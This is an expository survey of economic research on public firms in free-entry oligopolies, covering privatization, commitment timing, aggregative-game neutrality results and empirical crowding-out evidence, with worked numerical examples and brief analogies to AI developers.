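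Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin (2009), in *Aggregative Oligopoly Games with Entry*, give the price-taking version a general basis. They study markets in which a firm's profit depends on its own action and on an aggregate, such as total output. They prove that, for any given aggregate, a firm that ignores its own influence on the aggregate produces more than one that considers it, and earns the highest profit possible. They also show that if buyers care only about the aggregate, a change in an established firm's conduct changes long-run welfare by exactly the change in that firm's profit. More profit for the public firm is therefore good for society, provided the firm doesn't try to get it by withholding output.

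The firm that tries to influence the price earns less, but private firms aren't making a mistake when they withhold output. Once the number of firms is settled, holding back does raise the price, for the public firm as well as for private ones. If seven private firms had already entered and were making 2 units each, a public firm that made 4 would push the price down to 2 and lose 6. Under marginal cost pricing it earns 2 only because potential entrants expect it to make 4 units, so the seventh never enters.

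This also matters for how a government pays the firm's managers. Poyago-Theotoky notes that the weight on profit in these models can represent private shareholders or a manager's incentive contract. A manager whose bonus depends on profit has a reason to withhold output once the number of rivals is settled, while one instructed to produce until marginal cost equals the market price does not. If entrants know about the bonus, they will expect the public firm to produce less, and more of them will enter.

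The price-taking rule doesn't always mean marginal cost pricing. In the example with varied products, buyers respond to a price index that combines all the prices and the number of versions. A public firm that maximizes its profit while taking this index as given charges 2.00, which is twice its unit cost but less than the 2.22 that private firms charge. It earns a profit of 0.1, and welfare is slightly higher than in a purely private market. The welfare-maximizing public firm charged 1.29 and lost 3.0. It treated the number of rivals as given when it set its price, so it ignored the versions that its low price would keep off the market. To do better, it would have to convince entrants in advance that it will charge 2.00.

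### The public firm as a way to regulate entry

With identical products, Matsumura and Kanda's public firm discourages some of the excess entry that a licence fee could prevent. In the numerical example, free entry without the public firm brings in eight private firms, though five would be best. When the public firm prices at marginal cost, six private firms enter, making seven firms in all. Total entry costs fall from 48 to 42. Production costs rise from 16 to 20, because the public firm's third and fourth units cost more to make than a private firm's first two. The net saving is 2, which equals the public firm's profit.

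Limiting the number of firms directly would work better here. Welfare is 133.3 with five private firms and no public firm, compared with 130 with a public firm and free entry. The ranking can reverse when entry is expensive. If the entry cost is 24, three private firms enter under free entry, and welfare is 72. A planner who can set the number of firms but not their output would allow two, which raises welfare to 77. With a public firm that prices at marginal cost, only one private firm enters, and welfare is 80.

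The public firm does better in this case because it changes how much is produced as well as the number of firms. The planner's two firms both withhold output, and the price is 10. The public firm withholds nothing and makes 8 units, its one rival makes 4, and the price is 8. Three private firms would charge the same price, but society would pay for entry three times instead of twice. When entry costs 6, there are many firms and the price is already low, so having one firm that doesn't withhold output is worth less.

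A government that uses both a licence limit and a public firm has to adjust the public firm's rule, because a binding limit fixes the number of rivals again. Suppose the entry cost is 6 and the public firm prices at marginal cost. The best limit is four private firms, and welfare is 132.5, which is less than five private firms achieve on their own. If the public firm instead maximizes profit under the same limit, welfare is 133.3. If it puts a weight of 0.5 on profit, welfare is 133.6.

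## Whether rivals enter before or after the public firm commits itself, 2006 to 2020

When the public firm in the numerical example prices at marginal cost, a seventh private firm stays out because of how much it expects the public firm to produce. It can rely on that expectation only if the public firm can't change its plans later. From 2006, economists studied what happens when a leading firm sets its output or aims before or after other firms decide whether to enter.

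### A leader that commits before others enter

Etro (2006), in *Aggressive leaders*, starts with a private market in which one firm chooses its output first. The other firms see that output and decide whether to pay the entry cost, and those that enter then choose their outputs at the same time. Each unit costs the same to make.

Suppose the price is 20 minus total output, each unit costs 4 to make and entry costs 4. Without a leader, a firm stops expanding when its margin, the price minus 4, equals its own output. Its profit before the entry cost is therefore the square of its output, so it breaks even at 2 units. Seven firms enter, total output is 14 and the price is 6.

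With a leader, the same two conditions apply to every follower, so each follower makes 2 units and the price stays at 6. The leader can change only the number of followers. Six enter if it makes 2 units, and two enter if it makes 10. The leader earns a margin of 2 on every unit, so it keeps expanding. At 12 units, one remaining follower would just break even. If that follower stays out, the price rises to 8 and the leader's profit rises from 20 to 44. The leader therefore makes 12 units and is the only firm in the market. In general, with demand *a* − *Q*, unit cost *c* and entry cost *F*, the leader makes *a* − *c* − 2√*F* units.

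Buyers pay 8 instead of 6, so their surplus falls from 98 to 72. Welfare still rises from 98 to 116, mostly because the entry cost is paid once instead of seven times.

If the leader instead faced six followers that could neither leave nor be replaced, it would make 8 units, and each follower would cut its output from 2 units to 1.14. A leader considers how much each rival will produce when the number of rivals is fixed, and how many rivals there will be when entry is free.

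Etro (2007) shows in *Stackelberg competition with endogenous entry* that keeping everyone out is less attractive when each additional unit costs more than the last. In the numerical market used in earlier sections, a leader would have to make 14 units to keep everyone out and would lose 20. Its best choice is to let followers enter, which holds the price at 4, and to expand until its marginal cost is also 4. It then makes 4 units, six followers enter, its profit is 2 and welfare is 130.

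Marginal cost pricing by a public firm gives exactly these results, although Etro's leader cares only about profit. In this market, a commercial firm that can commit itself before others enter therefore does as much for welfare as a public firm.

The same holds for the earlier example with varied products, where the public firm would have done best to convince entrants in advance that it would charge 2.00. Etro derives the same price for a private leader in this kind of market, while its followers charge 2.22. If the number of firms were fixed, a price leader would charge more than its followers because they would respond by raising their own prices, but under free entry a high price would only attract more firms.

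A firm can also commit itself by investing. If it spends heavily on cutting its production costs before competition begins, potential entrants can expect it to produce a lot or charge little. Etro finds that under free entry such a firm always invests so as to compete more aggressively. If it instead faced a fixed number of rivals that compete on price, it would hold back on investment to keep all prices high. He concludes that a dominant market share may be a result of easy entry, and that competition authorities should promote entry instead of fighting market leaders.

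These results depend on entrants believing the commitment. If the leader in the first example could revise its output after the others had stayed out, it would cut production from 12 units to 8 and charge 12. Potential entrants would foresee this and enter. Etro concedes that a commitment may not be credible in the long run. He thinks commitment is plausible where firms fix production for a season, where prices are costly to change, or where a firm has already spent money on research.

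### A public firm that produces before or after its rivals

Ino and Matsumura (2009), in *What role should public enterprises play in free-entry markets?*, compare a public firm that produces before, at the same time as, or after its private rivals. They find that when private firms can enter and leave, welfare is highest if the public firm produces last and lowest if it produces first. This looks like the opposite of Etro's result, in which going first raised welfare.

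The numerical market gives the same ranking if private firms decide whether to enter before anyone produces.

| Who produces first | Public firm's output | Private firms | Price | Welfare under free entry | Welfare with six fixed rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public firm | 2.46 | 6.8 | 4.00 | 128.8 | 131.0 |
| All together | 4.00 | 6.0 | 4.00 | 130.0 | 130.0 |
| Private firms | 3.67 | 5.2 | 3.67 | 134.0 | 132.1 |

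In this sequence, even a public firm that produces before its rivals does so after they have entered. It takes their number as given and holds back so that they will produce more, which is good policy when that number is fixed. But potential entrants foresee that it will hold back, so more of them enter, and the additional entry costs exceed the gain from holding back.

Etro's leader acts one stage earlier, when its output can still affect who enters. A public firm that could fix its output at that stage would choose 4 units, and welfare would be 130, the same as when all firms choose output simultaneously. In the numerical market, moving first lowers welfare only if the public firm does so too late to influence entry.

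The timing matters much less for private leaders. Lee and colleagues report that Ino and Matsumura later found that private leadership improves welfare whether the leader produces before or after entry. In the numerical market, a private leader makes 4 units if it commits before entry and 3.2 if it commits after. Welfare is 130 in the first case and 129.7 in the second, compared with 128 without a leader. A private leader expands in both cases to take customers from its rivals. A public firm counts its rivals' profits as part of welfare, so once they are in the market it limits its own output to leave them more sales.

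When the public firm produces last, private firms know that it will expand until the price equals its marginal cost. If one of them withholds a unit, the public firm produces half a unit more. Withholding therefore raises the price only half as much, so private firms withhold less. Each makes 2.45 units instead of 2, which spreads its entry cost over more units and lets it break even at a price of 3.67. Buyers gain from the lower price, and society spends less on entry because fewer firms enter. These gains depend on the public firm having the capacity to fill the gap and on its rivals being unable to adjust their output after seeing what it does.

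Ino and Matsumura add that some important earlier results on privatization fail when the public firm moves last. One of these is Matsumura and Kanda's test, that a public firm is worth having only if it doesn't lose money. In the numerical market, the public firm earns 0.75 but raises welfare by 6.0 compared with a purely private market. If entry cost it 9 instead of 6, it would lose 2.25 and still raise welfare by 3.0. Most of its contribution comes from its effect on rivals' output, which doesn't appear in its accounts.

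The table allows fractional numbers of firms. If only whole firms can enter, the ranking can depend on the market's exact size, as the effect of a weight on profit did earlier. The ranking still holds in the slightly larger market, where the price is 20.5 minus total output. Welfare there is 137.0 if the public firm produces first, 138.7 if all firms produce at the same time and 142.9 if the public firm produces last.

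Hsu, Lee and Wang show in *Undesirable Free Entry in Oligopoly with Foreign Competitors* that too many private firms enter a closed economy whatever the order of moves, even when the public firm produces last. In the numerical market, the best number of private rivals is four in all three cases.

### When the government decides after entry

A government usually sets its firm's aims, for instance by selling shares to private investors, rather than choosing the firm's output. Most models assume that it does this before private firms enter. Lee and colleagues point out that the order is often reversed. Japan opened its telecommunications market in 1985 and then sold shares in NTT, the former state monopoly, from 1986 to 2016. It began to relax restrictions on entry into banking and life insurance in the 1970s, but did not sell shares in Japan Post, which partly owns the country's largest bank,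 until 2015.

In their model, private firms enter, the government chooses the degree of privatization, and then all firms choose their outputs. With six private firms already in the numerical market, the government's best choice is a weight of 0.6 on profit. Potential entrants anticipate this, and entry continues until there are about 6.8 private firms and the government's preferred weight is 0.63. The public firm then makes only 2.46 units.

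Buyers still pay 4, but welfare is 128.8 instead of the 130 it would have been if the government could have committed to a weight of zero. These figures match those for a public firm that produces first after entry, because the government can steer the firm's output in the same way by choosing the weight.

Both the government and the entrants act sensibly at every step, but the government wants entrants to expect a tough public firm and then prefers a mild one once they are in the market. Similarly, a pause by an AI lab could draw in only those developers that learn of it, or expect it, before deciding whether to enter.

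The error goes the other way if the private firms are foreign and the government disregards their profits. After they have entered, the government wants its firm to push the price down so that less money goes abroad. Expecting this, only about 4.6 private firms enter the market in the numerical example. The public firm makes 6.8 units, the last of which costs 6.8 to produce and sells for 4, and it loses 1.9. This does not reduce foreign profits in the long run, because free entry brings them to zero anyway. Welfare is 126.1. It would be 130 if the government committed itself to a weight of 0.75 on profit, but after entry the government prefers 0.4.

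Lee and colleagues prove that, with linear demand and quadratic costs, the two errors cancel out at some level of foreign ownership. In the numerical market, that level is one third.

Governments find it easier to sell shares than to buy them back. According to Lee and colleagues, this helps when competitors are foreign, since a government that has already sold its shares will struggle to make the firm a tougher competitor later. When competitors are domestic, the government needs a way to stop itself from selling. They suggest a law that sets a minimum public stake, such as the one that requires the Japanese state to hold a third of NTT. But legislators can amend such a law, as Japan did in 2012 when it lowered the state's required stake in Japan Tobacco from two thirds to one third.

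### When one entrant makes room for the next

In the markets considered so far, each new firm lowers the earnings of existing firms, so entry eventually stops. *Multiple Long-Run Equilibria in a Free-Entry Mixed Oligopoly* (Haraguchi and Matsumura, 2018) shows that this may not hold if the government sets the degree of privatization after entry and every firm's marginal cost is constant.

Suppose we add a public firm with a unit cost of 4.8 to the market in Etro's linear example, where private firms have a unit cost of 4 and an entry cost of 4. The government wants private firms to take over some of the public firm's output because they produce more cheaply. The more private firms there are, the more output they can take over, and the more weight the government puts on profit to make its own firm produce less.

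| Private firms | Weight on profit the government chooses | Earnings of each private firm | Profit after entry cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 2.56 | −1.44 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 5.76 | 1.76 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 10.24 | 6.24 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 7.84 | 3.84 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 5.76 | 1.76 |
| 6 | 1.00 | 4.41 | 0.41 |
| 7 | 1.00 | 3.48 | −0.52 |

When the second and third private firms enter, the private firms already in the market earn more. The government becomes more lenient with each of these entries, and each private firm gains more from that than it loses to the added competition. Once the public firm is fully private, the government cannot become more lenient, so further entry lowers earnings as usual.

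This market can settle in two ways. If nobody expects others to enter, nobody does, because a single entrant would lose 1.44. The public firm then supplies everyone at a price of 4.80, and welfare is 115.5, excluding any entry cost the public firm has already paid. If firms expect others to enter, six do, the government privatizes its firm, the price is 6.10 and welfare is 100.8. A third balance point, at about 1.5 firms, is unstable. With fewer firms, entrants lose money and leave, while with more, each new entrant attracts another until there are six.

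Haraguchi and Matsumura prove that full privatization gives the lowest welfare of any policy in this setting, yet the government chooses it once the private firms have entered. If the government could commit to keeping its firm fully public, the price would stay at 4.80. A private firm could then earn no more than 0.64, and none would enter.

How common such markets are depends on how fast costs rise with output. *Profit-enhancing entries in mixed oligopolies* (Haraguchi and Matsumura, 2020) finds that the effect persists whenever the public firm's marginal cost is constant, even if private firms' costs rise. If all firms have the same costs and marginal cost rises by more than about 0.62 with each unit, entry always lowers profits and there is only one long-run outcome. In the numerical market it rises by 1, so the earlier results for that market still hold. When the paper counts only whole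 firms and compares one private rival with two, the increase must be no more than about 0.17 for the second rival to raise the first's profit. When rivals enter, a government has the most reason to restrain a public firm that can expand cheaply, because cutting that firm's output does little to lower its marginal cost.

They also offer some evidence that governments respond to entry. In Japanese banking, the number of firms fell and the government postponed and scaled down privatization. In electricity, the number of firms grew and the government fully privatized J-Power. Two industries are limited evidence, and the electricity case is doubtful because Lee and colleagues date J-Power's privatization to 2004, before the market opened, and use it as an example of a government that acted first.

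### Too little entry beside a public firm

A new firm can also help its rivals directly by investing in something they all use. Yoshikawa (2019), in *Free Entry into a Co-opetitive Mixed Oligopoly*, studies firms that compete for customers but share the benefits of such investment. His examples include a Wi-Fi network set up jointly by French mobile operators, one of them partly state-owned, and spending on product safety in an industry with a shared reputation. The safety example also applies to AI developers, though he doesn't discuss them.

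In his model, the public firm's weight on profit is fixed from the start. Private firms enter, then all firms choose how much to invest, and then how much to produce. The price buyers will pay rises one for one with total investment. Business stealing tends to make entry excessive here too, but an entrant also affects how much the industry invests. If the public firm is mostly public, total investment rises when a private firm enters. The entrant ignores the benefit to the others, so too few firms may enter. If the public firm is mostly private, each firm relies more on the others' investment as more firms enter, and total investment falls. Business stealing and the fall in investment then both make entry excessive.

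In Yoshikawa's numerical example, too many private firms enter when the public firm maximizes only profit (2.35 enter, and 0.69 would be best) or puts a weight of 0.5 on welfare (2.62 enter, and 1.21 would be best). Too few enter when the weight is 0.8 (0.28 enter, and 0.48 would be best).

By his equations, excess entry beside the fully private firm lowers welfare by about a fifth, from about 22.4 to 17.7. The shortage of entry at a weight of 0.8 lowers it by only about a tenth of one percent, and in that case the free-entry and optimal numbers of entrants are both less than one.

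At a weight of 0.9, no private firm enters, and Yoshikawa gives the best number of private firms as infinite. This can't be right, because each firm costs 3 to set up and total output approaches a finite limit. Recalculating from his model gives a best number of zero, so there is no shortage at that weight. His argument that a public firm can leave a market with too few rivals is sound in principle, but in his example the shortage is slight and appears only in a narrow range of weights. He recommends that governments subsidize entry beside a mostly public firm, but in this example the subsidy would bring almost no gain.

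## When the public firm leaves total output unchanged: results from 2012 to 2020

In Matsumura and Kanda's model, the public firm can't change total output in the long run, but it still affects welfare through its own profit. In *Mixed oligopoly, public firm behavior, and free private entry* (2012), Bennett and La Manna assumed that the public firm produces as much as it can without making a loss, so it never keeps a profit. They found that output, total cost and welfare are then the same as in a market with no public firm.

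In the numerical market from earlier sections, such a firm breaks even at 6 units, two more than it would make under marginal cost pricing. Five private firms make the other 10 units. Welfare is 128, the same as with eight private firms and no public one. The public firm gives up a profit of 2 by expanding from 4 units to 6, and that profit would have raised welfare to 130.

Bennett and La Manna think this describes public firms more realistically than welfare maximization does. Managers may care about output, sales, jobs or growth, and the result is the same for any aim that more output serves, because the firm expands until it only just breaks even. The rule also takes less information to enforce. An AI lab that spent whatever it earned on growth would behave much the same way.

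### The model with constant unit costs

Bennett and La Manna work mainly with constant unit costs. The price is *a* − *Q*, where *Q* is total output. A private firm pays an entry cost of *K* and then produces at no further cost. The public firm has a fixed cost of *K*₀ and a unit cost of *c*₀, and one of these may be higher than a private firm's.

A private firm stops expanding when the price equals its own output *q*. It then earns *q*², so under free entry it makes √*K* units, and the price is √*K* too. The public firm earns √*K* − *c*₀ on each unit and has to cover *K*₀, which gives it an output of

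*q*₀ = *K*₀ / (√*K* − *c*₀).

Private firms supply the rest, and their number is

*n* = (*a* − √*K* − *q*₀) / √*K*.

Total output is *a* − √*K* with or without the public firm, so the price and total revenue are the same too. Every firm breaks even, so total cost is also the same. Since buyers pay the same price and no firm makes a profit, welfare is unchanged, even if the private firms are foreign.

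In Etro's linear market from the previous section, the price is 20 minus total output, private firms have a unit cost of 4 and entry costs 4. (Measured from the private unit cost, *a* is 16.) Without a public firm, seven private firms make 14 units at a price of 6 and spend 84 in all. If a public firm enters with the same fixed cost but a unit cost of 5.5, it earns 0.5 a unit at that price, so it needs to sell 8 units to cover its fixed cost. Three private firms remain. The public firm spends 48 and the private firms spend 36, so total spending is still 84.

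In this example the public firm replaces four private firms. Estrin and de Meza argued in 1995 that a public firm of this kind replaces exactly one, but Bennett and La Manna point out that this can't be right if the public firm has any cost disadvantage.

### Would a public monopoly be better?

Bennett and La Manna also find that, whenever a mixed market is viable, welfare would be higher if the public firm served everyone. It would still have to break even, but only one firm would pay the fixed cost.

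| Public firm's unit cost | Its output in the mixed market | Private firms | Price under public monopoly | Welfare under public monopoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.00 | 2 | 6 | 4.25 | 124.0 |
| 5.00 | 4 | 5 | 5.27 | 108.5 |
| 5.50 | 8 | 3 | 5.78 | 101.1 |
| 5.67 | 12 | 1 | 5.95 | 98.7 |

The mixed market and the all-private market both have a price of 6 and a welfare of 98, whatever the public firm's cost. A public firm with higher unit costs produces more in the mixed market, because it earns less on each unit and has to sell more to break even. Above a unit cost of 5.67, no mixed market with at least one private firm is viable. Between 5.67 and 5.71, a public monopoly gives slightly higher welfare than the all-private market, but at a unit cost of 6 it gives only 94.0, so the all-private market is better. Bennett and La Manna say that the all-private market becomes better as soon as the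 mixed market stops being viable, but their proof reverses an inequality.

They warn that a public firm without competitors might let its costs rise until the private market would have been better. The result also does not hold if each additional unit costs more than the last. In the numerical market, a public monopoly that broke even would make 13.0 units at a price of 6.97, and welfare would be 84.8 instead of 128.

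With constant unit costs, the mixed market is also fragile, which the article doesn't discuss. Suppose one of the three private firms exits when the public firm's unit cost is 5.5. The public firm can then spread its fixed cost over more units, so it expands its output to 10.3 and still breaks even. The price falls to 5.89, and the two remaining private firms lose 0.44 each. Once they exit too, only the public firm is left, and a private firm that entered would lose money. If a fourth private firm had entered instead, the public firm couldn't have broken even at any output.

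The mixed market is therefore a tipping point between a public monopoly and a private market, much like the unstable balance in Haraguchi and Matsumura's model. The numerical market, where costs rise with output, has no such tipping point. If one of its five private firms leaves, the public firm expands to only 7.0 units. The four remaining private firms each make a profit of 1.08, which attracts a fifth firm again.

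### Why entry fixes the total

Bennett and La Manna's public firm differs from Matsumura and Kanda's in its aim and often in its costs, yet neither changes total output. Anderson and colleagues trace such results to a property shared by many markets, which they call aggregative games. In an aggregative game, each firm's profit depends only on its own action, such as its output, and on the aggregate, the sum of all firms' actions. In Cournot's market, for example, a firm earns the same profit from a given output whether its rivals' 14 units come from two firms or seven.

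Some markets in which firms set prices also qualify. In the example with varied products, buyers spend 100 in total, and each firm's share of that spending is its 1/price divided by the sum of 1/price over all firms. We can therefore treat 1/price as the firm's action, so that a low price counts as a large action.

Anderson and colleagues prove their neutrality result under three main assumptions. First, a firm's profit falls when its rivals choose larger actions. Second, its profit varies smoothly with its own action and has a single peak. Third, if its rivals increase their actions by one unit in total, the firm reduces its own by less than one unit.

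Let *A* be the aggregate and π(*A*, *a*) the profit, before the entry cost, of a firm that chooses action *a*. Raising *a* by one unit also raises *A* by one unit. At the firm's best choice, the two effects on its profit cancel out:

π₁ + π₂ = 0,

where π₁ is the effect of a larger aggregate and π₂ is the effect of a larger own action with the aggregate held constant.

For each value of the aggregate, there is one action that the firm would choose in a market with that aggregate. Call it *r*(*A*). In the numerical market, a private firm stops expanding when the price, 20 − *Q*, equals twice its output, so *r*(*Q*) = (20 − *Q*)/2. The profit that goes with it is π\*(*A*) = π(*A*, *r*(*A*)), and it changes with the aggregate at the rate

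dπ\*/d*A* = π₁ + π₂*r*′(*A*) = π₁[1 − *r*′(*A*)].

The first factor, π₁, is negative because larger rivals hurt the firm. The bracket is positive because the third assumption keeps *r*′ below 1. A larger aggregate therefore always means lower profit.

Under free entry, the marginal entrant's profit before the entry cost must equal the entry cost:

π\*(*A*) = *K*.

Since π\* falls steadily as *A* rises, only one value of *A* can satisfy this equation. The equation does not include any property of the established firms, so their costs, number and aims can change without changing the aggregate, provided that some marginal entrants are in the market before and after. In the numerical market, π\*(*Q*) is 0.375(20 − *Q*)². Setting it equal to 6 gives a total output of 16, whatever the public firm does.

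*Aggregative Games and Oligopoly Theory* (Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin, 2019) replaces the marginal entrants with many tiny firms that ignore their own influence on the market. The same neutrality holds, so it doesn't depend on entrants acting strategically.

### What changes when the total does not

Anderson and colleagues say an established firm becomes more aggressive if it would now choose a larger action at any given aggregate. Because the aggregate ends up unchanged, fewer entrants remain when a firm becomes more aggressive, and more enter when it becomes less so. Every other firm that stays in the market chooses the same action and earns the same profit as before. If several established firms change at once, the number of entrants depends only on the sum of their actions, so it stays the same if one firm's increase equals another's cut.

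The example with varied products works the same way. The aggregate is about 2.5 with or without the public firm. When the government privatizes its firm, the firm's price rises from 1.29 to 2.22 and its action falls from 0.78 to 0.45. New firms, each with an action of 0.45, make up the difference. This is why Anderson, de Palma and Thisse found in 1997 that privatization left buyers no better or worse off.

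The result also implies that a merger does not hurt buyers in the long run. Suppose two of the eight private firms in the numerical market merge and keep both plants. The merged firm cuts output because it takes into account that each plant's output lowers the price the other receives. With six rivals, the price rises to 4.29, which attracts new firms until it returns to 4. The merged plants then make 1.33 units each instead of 2 and together lose 3.1. Anderson and colleagues conclude that under these conditions governments can leave mergers alone.

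Economists who study actual mergers have reversed this argument. *Mergers, Entry, and Consumer Welfare* (Caradonna, Miller and Sheu, 2021 draft, published in 2025) found that under two standard forms of demand, any entry that leaves buyers as well off as before the merger also makes the merger unprofitable. Companies presumably propose only mergers they expect to be profitable, so if a proposed merger doesn't cut their costs, an antitrust authority can often infer that they don't expect much entry. The inference is weaker if the entrant's product is a distant substitute for theirs.

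*Mergers, Entry, and Consumer Welfare* (Caradonna, Miller and Sheu, 2025), the published version, adds that when entry may follow a merger, larger cost savings don't always benefit buyers. A merged firm with very low costs could charge less, but it might also keep an entrant out.

A similar inference might apply to a public firm or an AI lab that limits its own output, hoping to reduce total output. This can work only if entry is restricted or one of the model's other conditions fails.

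### When the neutrality result fails

Total output stays unchanged only if the entrants are alike. Suppose that the first private firm in the numerical market can enter for 2.5 and each later one pays 0.5 more, so that the eighth pays 6. Without a public firm, eight private firms still enter and make 16 units. If a public firm that prices at marginal cost then joins them, total output first rises to 16.67. The private firms with the highest entry costs leave, but the remaining ones have lower entry costs and can survive at a lower price. Output settles at 16.24 units with 6.6 private firms, so about a third of the initial increase lasts. If every private firm had paid 6 to enter, two would have left and output would have returned to 16.

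Anderson and colleagues prove in general that when entry costs differ, a more aggressive established firm raises the aggregate and reduces the number of firms. The size of the effect depends on how steeply entry costs rise from one potential entrant to the next, which we can't learn from theory.

The proof also assumes that the same kind of marginal entrant faces the same entry cost before and after the change, so the result can fail if the established firm changes either one. If a public firm published research that halved the cost of entry from 6 to 3, total output in the numerical market would rise from 16 to 17.2.

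A third condition is that firms' profits don't affect demand. If the owners spend part of any extra profit on the industry's own products, demand rises, and so does the aggregate. A public firm that makes a profit can then raise total output slightly, while one that makes a loss lowers it. Anderson and colleagues use this to explain why Shimomura and Thisse found that an additional large firm benefited both buyers and the other large firms. The effect is likely to be small when the owners spend little of their money on the industry's products.

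The result can hold even when wages can change. *Mixed Oligopoly and Privatization in General Equilibrium* (Fujiwara, 2015) models a whole economy in which every industry has one partly public firm and all firms hire from the same pool of workers. With a fixed number of private firms, privatization lowers wages and welfare. With free entry, new firms hire the workers that the public firms no longer need, and output, wages and welfare stay the same. But entry uses no labour in this model, and welfare depends only on what people consume, so the additional firms don't reduce welfare. Fujiwara calls his results too extreme to be of much use in practical policy.

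Neutrality also requires at least one marginal entrant in the market and others that could still join. Etro's leader with constant unit costs kept every follower out, and total output fell from 14 units to 12. If no potential entrants remain, or a licence limit or scarce input keeps the next firm out, the short-run analysis applies for as long as that lasts. If the public firm then cuts its output, total output falls, as it did with six fixed rivals.

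Total output can also change because the number of firms must be a whole number. Anderson and colleagues show that in markets like Cournot's, where firms produce less when their rivals produce more, the total can fall short of its free-entry level by at most one entrant's output. In the numerical market, this limit is 2 units out of 16 when the entry cost is 6, and 4 units out of 12 when it is 24. The neutrality result is therefore least precise in industries with a few very large firms, and frontier AI development looks like such an industry today.

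The result also depends on the order of moves. The proof applies when firms choose their actions at the same time after entry, or when a leader commits beforehand. In the previous section, the public firm produced last, and total output rose to 16.33 because private firms withheld less.

Anderson and colleagues give their most basic caveat at the end of both papers. An aggregative game assumes that every firm competes equally with every other, and this assumption builds in neutrality. But competition is often local. A state-owned petrol station, for example, takes customers from nearby stations and hardly any from those across the country. A potential entrant's profit then depends on its neighbours rather than on a single total. They note that models of local competition can give quite different results but are hard to solve beyond simple cases.

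### Neutrality when the government also subsidizes output

Researchers have separately studied whether the public firm matters if the government can correct the market in other ways. White showed in 1996 that with a fixed number of firms, privatization changes nothing if the government subsidizes production by the right amount, because the subsidy makes private firms produce what a public firm would.

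Under free entry, a subsidy also attracts firms. In the numerical market, a subsidy of 1 per unit leaves each private firm's output at 2 but brings in firms until total output rises to 17 and the price falls to 3. The additional unit costs society 4, including the cost of entry, and is worth less than that to buyers. The best uniform subsidy is therefore zero, and privatizing a public firm that prices at marginal cost lowers welfare from 130 to 128.

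In *Privatization Neutrality Theorem in Free Entry Markets*, Matsumura and Okumura (2017) considered a minimum output for every firm instead of a subsidy. They showed that privatization makes no difference under the best such minimum, whether all firms produce at the same time or some produce first. In the numerical market, the best minimum is about 3.46 units, the output at which a firm's average cost is lowest. Free entry then lowers the price to 3.46, which equals marginal cost. A public firm that prices at marginal cost would choose the same output as its private rivals, so selling it changes nothing. Welfare is 136.7, compared with the 130 that a public firm achieves on its own.

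In these models, selling the firm doesn't change its technology. Tomaru, Wang and Qi (2025), in *Privatization Neutrality Theorem in Free Entry Markets With Efficiency Gap*, instead let partial privatization narrow the efficiency gap between the public firm and its rivals. They find that a government may then privatize too little or too much. It may privatize too much when it combines privatization with subsidies under free entry.

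### When it matters who produces

The composition of output can affect welfare even if the total stays the same. Anderson and colleagues prove that when firms compete in prices, buyers care only about the aggregate if the ratio of any two products' sales depends on those two products alone. Under this condition, a new product takes customers from all existing products in proportion to their sales. With other kinds of demand, the market can still be an aggregative game in which entry fixes the total, but buyers also care who supplies it.

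One such case is the market with varied products from the discussion of excess entry, with *s* equal to 0.5 and an entry cost of 37.5. Three private firms make 5 units each, the price is 10 and welfare is 75. A public firm with the same costs then enters and expands until it just breaks even, as in Bennett and La Manna's model. It makes 7.5 units and sells them at 8.75. Private firms still make 5 units each and sell them at 10, but only 1.5 of these firms remain. Total output is still 15 and no firm makes a profit, but welfare rises to 79.7. Buyers have slightly less variety, but they get half of their units at a lower price.

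People who don't buy the product may also care about who makes it. Anderson and colleagues give the example of firms that pollute by different amounts, where shifting output towards cleaner firms raises welfare even though total output is the same. Suppose each unit from a private firm in the numerical market does harm worth 2, and the public firm's units do none.

| Public firm's output | Private firms | Public firm's profit | Harm | Welfare |
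|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | – | 32 | 96 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 24 | 106 |
| 6 | 5 | 0 | 20 | 108 |
| 8 | 4 | −6 | 16 | 106 |

The public firm should now expand output beyond the level set by marginal cost pricing, until its last unit costs 2 more than the price, because each unit it makes displaces a private firm's unit that does harm worth 2. Its best output is 6, where it breaks even. If it cut back to 4 out of caution, another private firm would enter and the harm would rise from 20 to 24.

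For AI, the equivalent would be a careful developer whose potential competitors are less careful but otherwise alike. In the model, such a developer has a reason to grow even if it can't change how much AI the industry supplies. That reason disappears if the difference in care is small, or if the developer's own products do as much harm as its rivals'.

The need to break even can also keep the firm below its best output. If each private unit did harm worth 4, the public firm should make 8 units, but it would then lose 6. Without a government or investors willing to cover that loss, it would have to stop at 6 units.

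## What happened to private entry when public or non-profit suppliers arrived

If the neutrality result held exactly, private suppliers would withdraw one unit for every unit that a new public supplier added. Economists call this loss of private supply crowding out. Total supply stays the same if crowding out is complete and rises if it is partial. A public supplier may also draw private firms in, for instance by making entry cheaper, and then private supply rises too. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to know both how much the public supplier added and how much private supply changed.

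Simple comparisons between places with and without a public supplier are a poor guide to its effect on private entry, because governments choose where to open. *The Economics of the Public Option* (Atal, Cuesta and colleagues, 2024) reports 13.6 private pharmacies per 100,000 people in Chilean counties with a public pharmacy and 7.7 in the rest. Mayors mostly opened public pharmacies in dense, high-income counties, so the gap is not evidence that they attract private ones. Better studies follow the same place over time, or compare it with places that had developed in the same way until the public supplier arrived.

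### State preschool in Georgia and Oklahoma

According to *The Impact of Universal Preschool on the Childcare Sector* (2013), a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) summary, the American state of Georgia made preschool available to every child of eligible age in 1995 by letting state money follow each child to any certified provider the parents chose. Oklahoma introduced universal preschool in 1998 through its existing public schools. Oklahoma's programme is therefore the closer of the two to a public firm, since Georgia's works more like a voucher.

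Bassok, Fitzpatrick and Loeb (2012), in *Does State Preschool Crowd-Out Private Provision?*, compared each state with a synthetic control, which is a mix of other places weighted to track the state closely before the reform. Any gap that opened afterwards was their estimate of the reform's effect. They also looked for a break in each state's own trend.

Formal childcare grew in both Oklahoma and Georgia. Bassok and colleagues found no crowding out in Oklahoma, but in Georgia some of the subsidized preschool replaced care that would have existed anyway. This need not have closed private centres, because a centre in Georgia could receive state money for children it would have looked after without the subsidy. NBER reports that new publicly funded centres tended to increase the total number of providers.

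The total rose, and in Oklahoma the public supply seems to have added to the private supply. This is the clearest evidence against complete crowding out in any of these markets, but it comes from only two reforms. Each comparison relies on one state, so some other local change in the same years could have hidden a modest loss of private care.

Price is one likely reason for the growth. In the earlier models, the public firm sells the same good as its rivals at the same price, so it mostly competes for the same buyers. A free preschool place can also attract a family that would not have paid for one.

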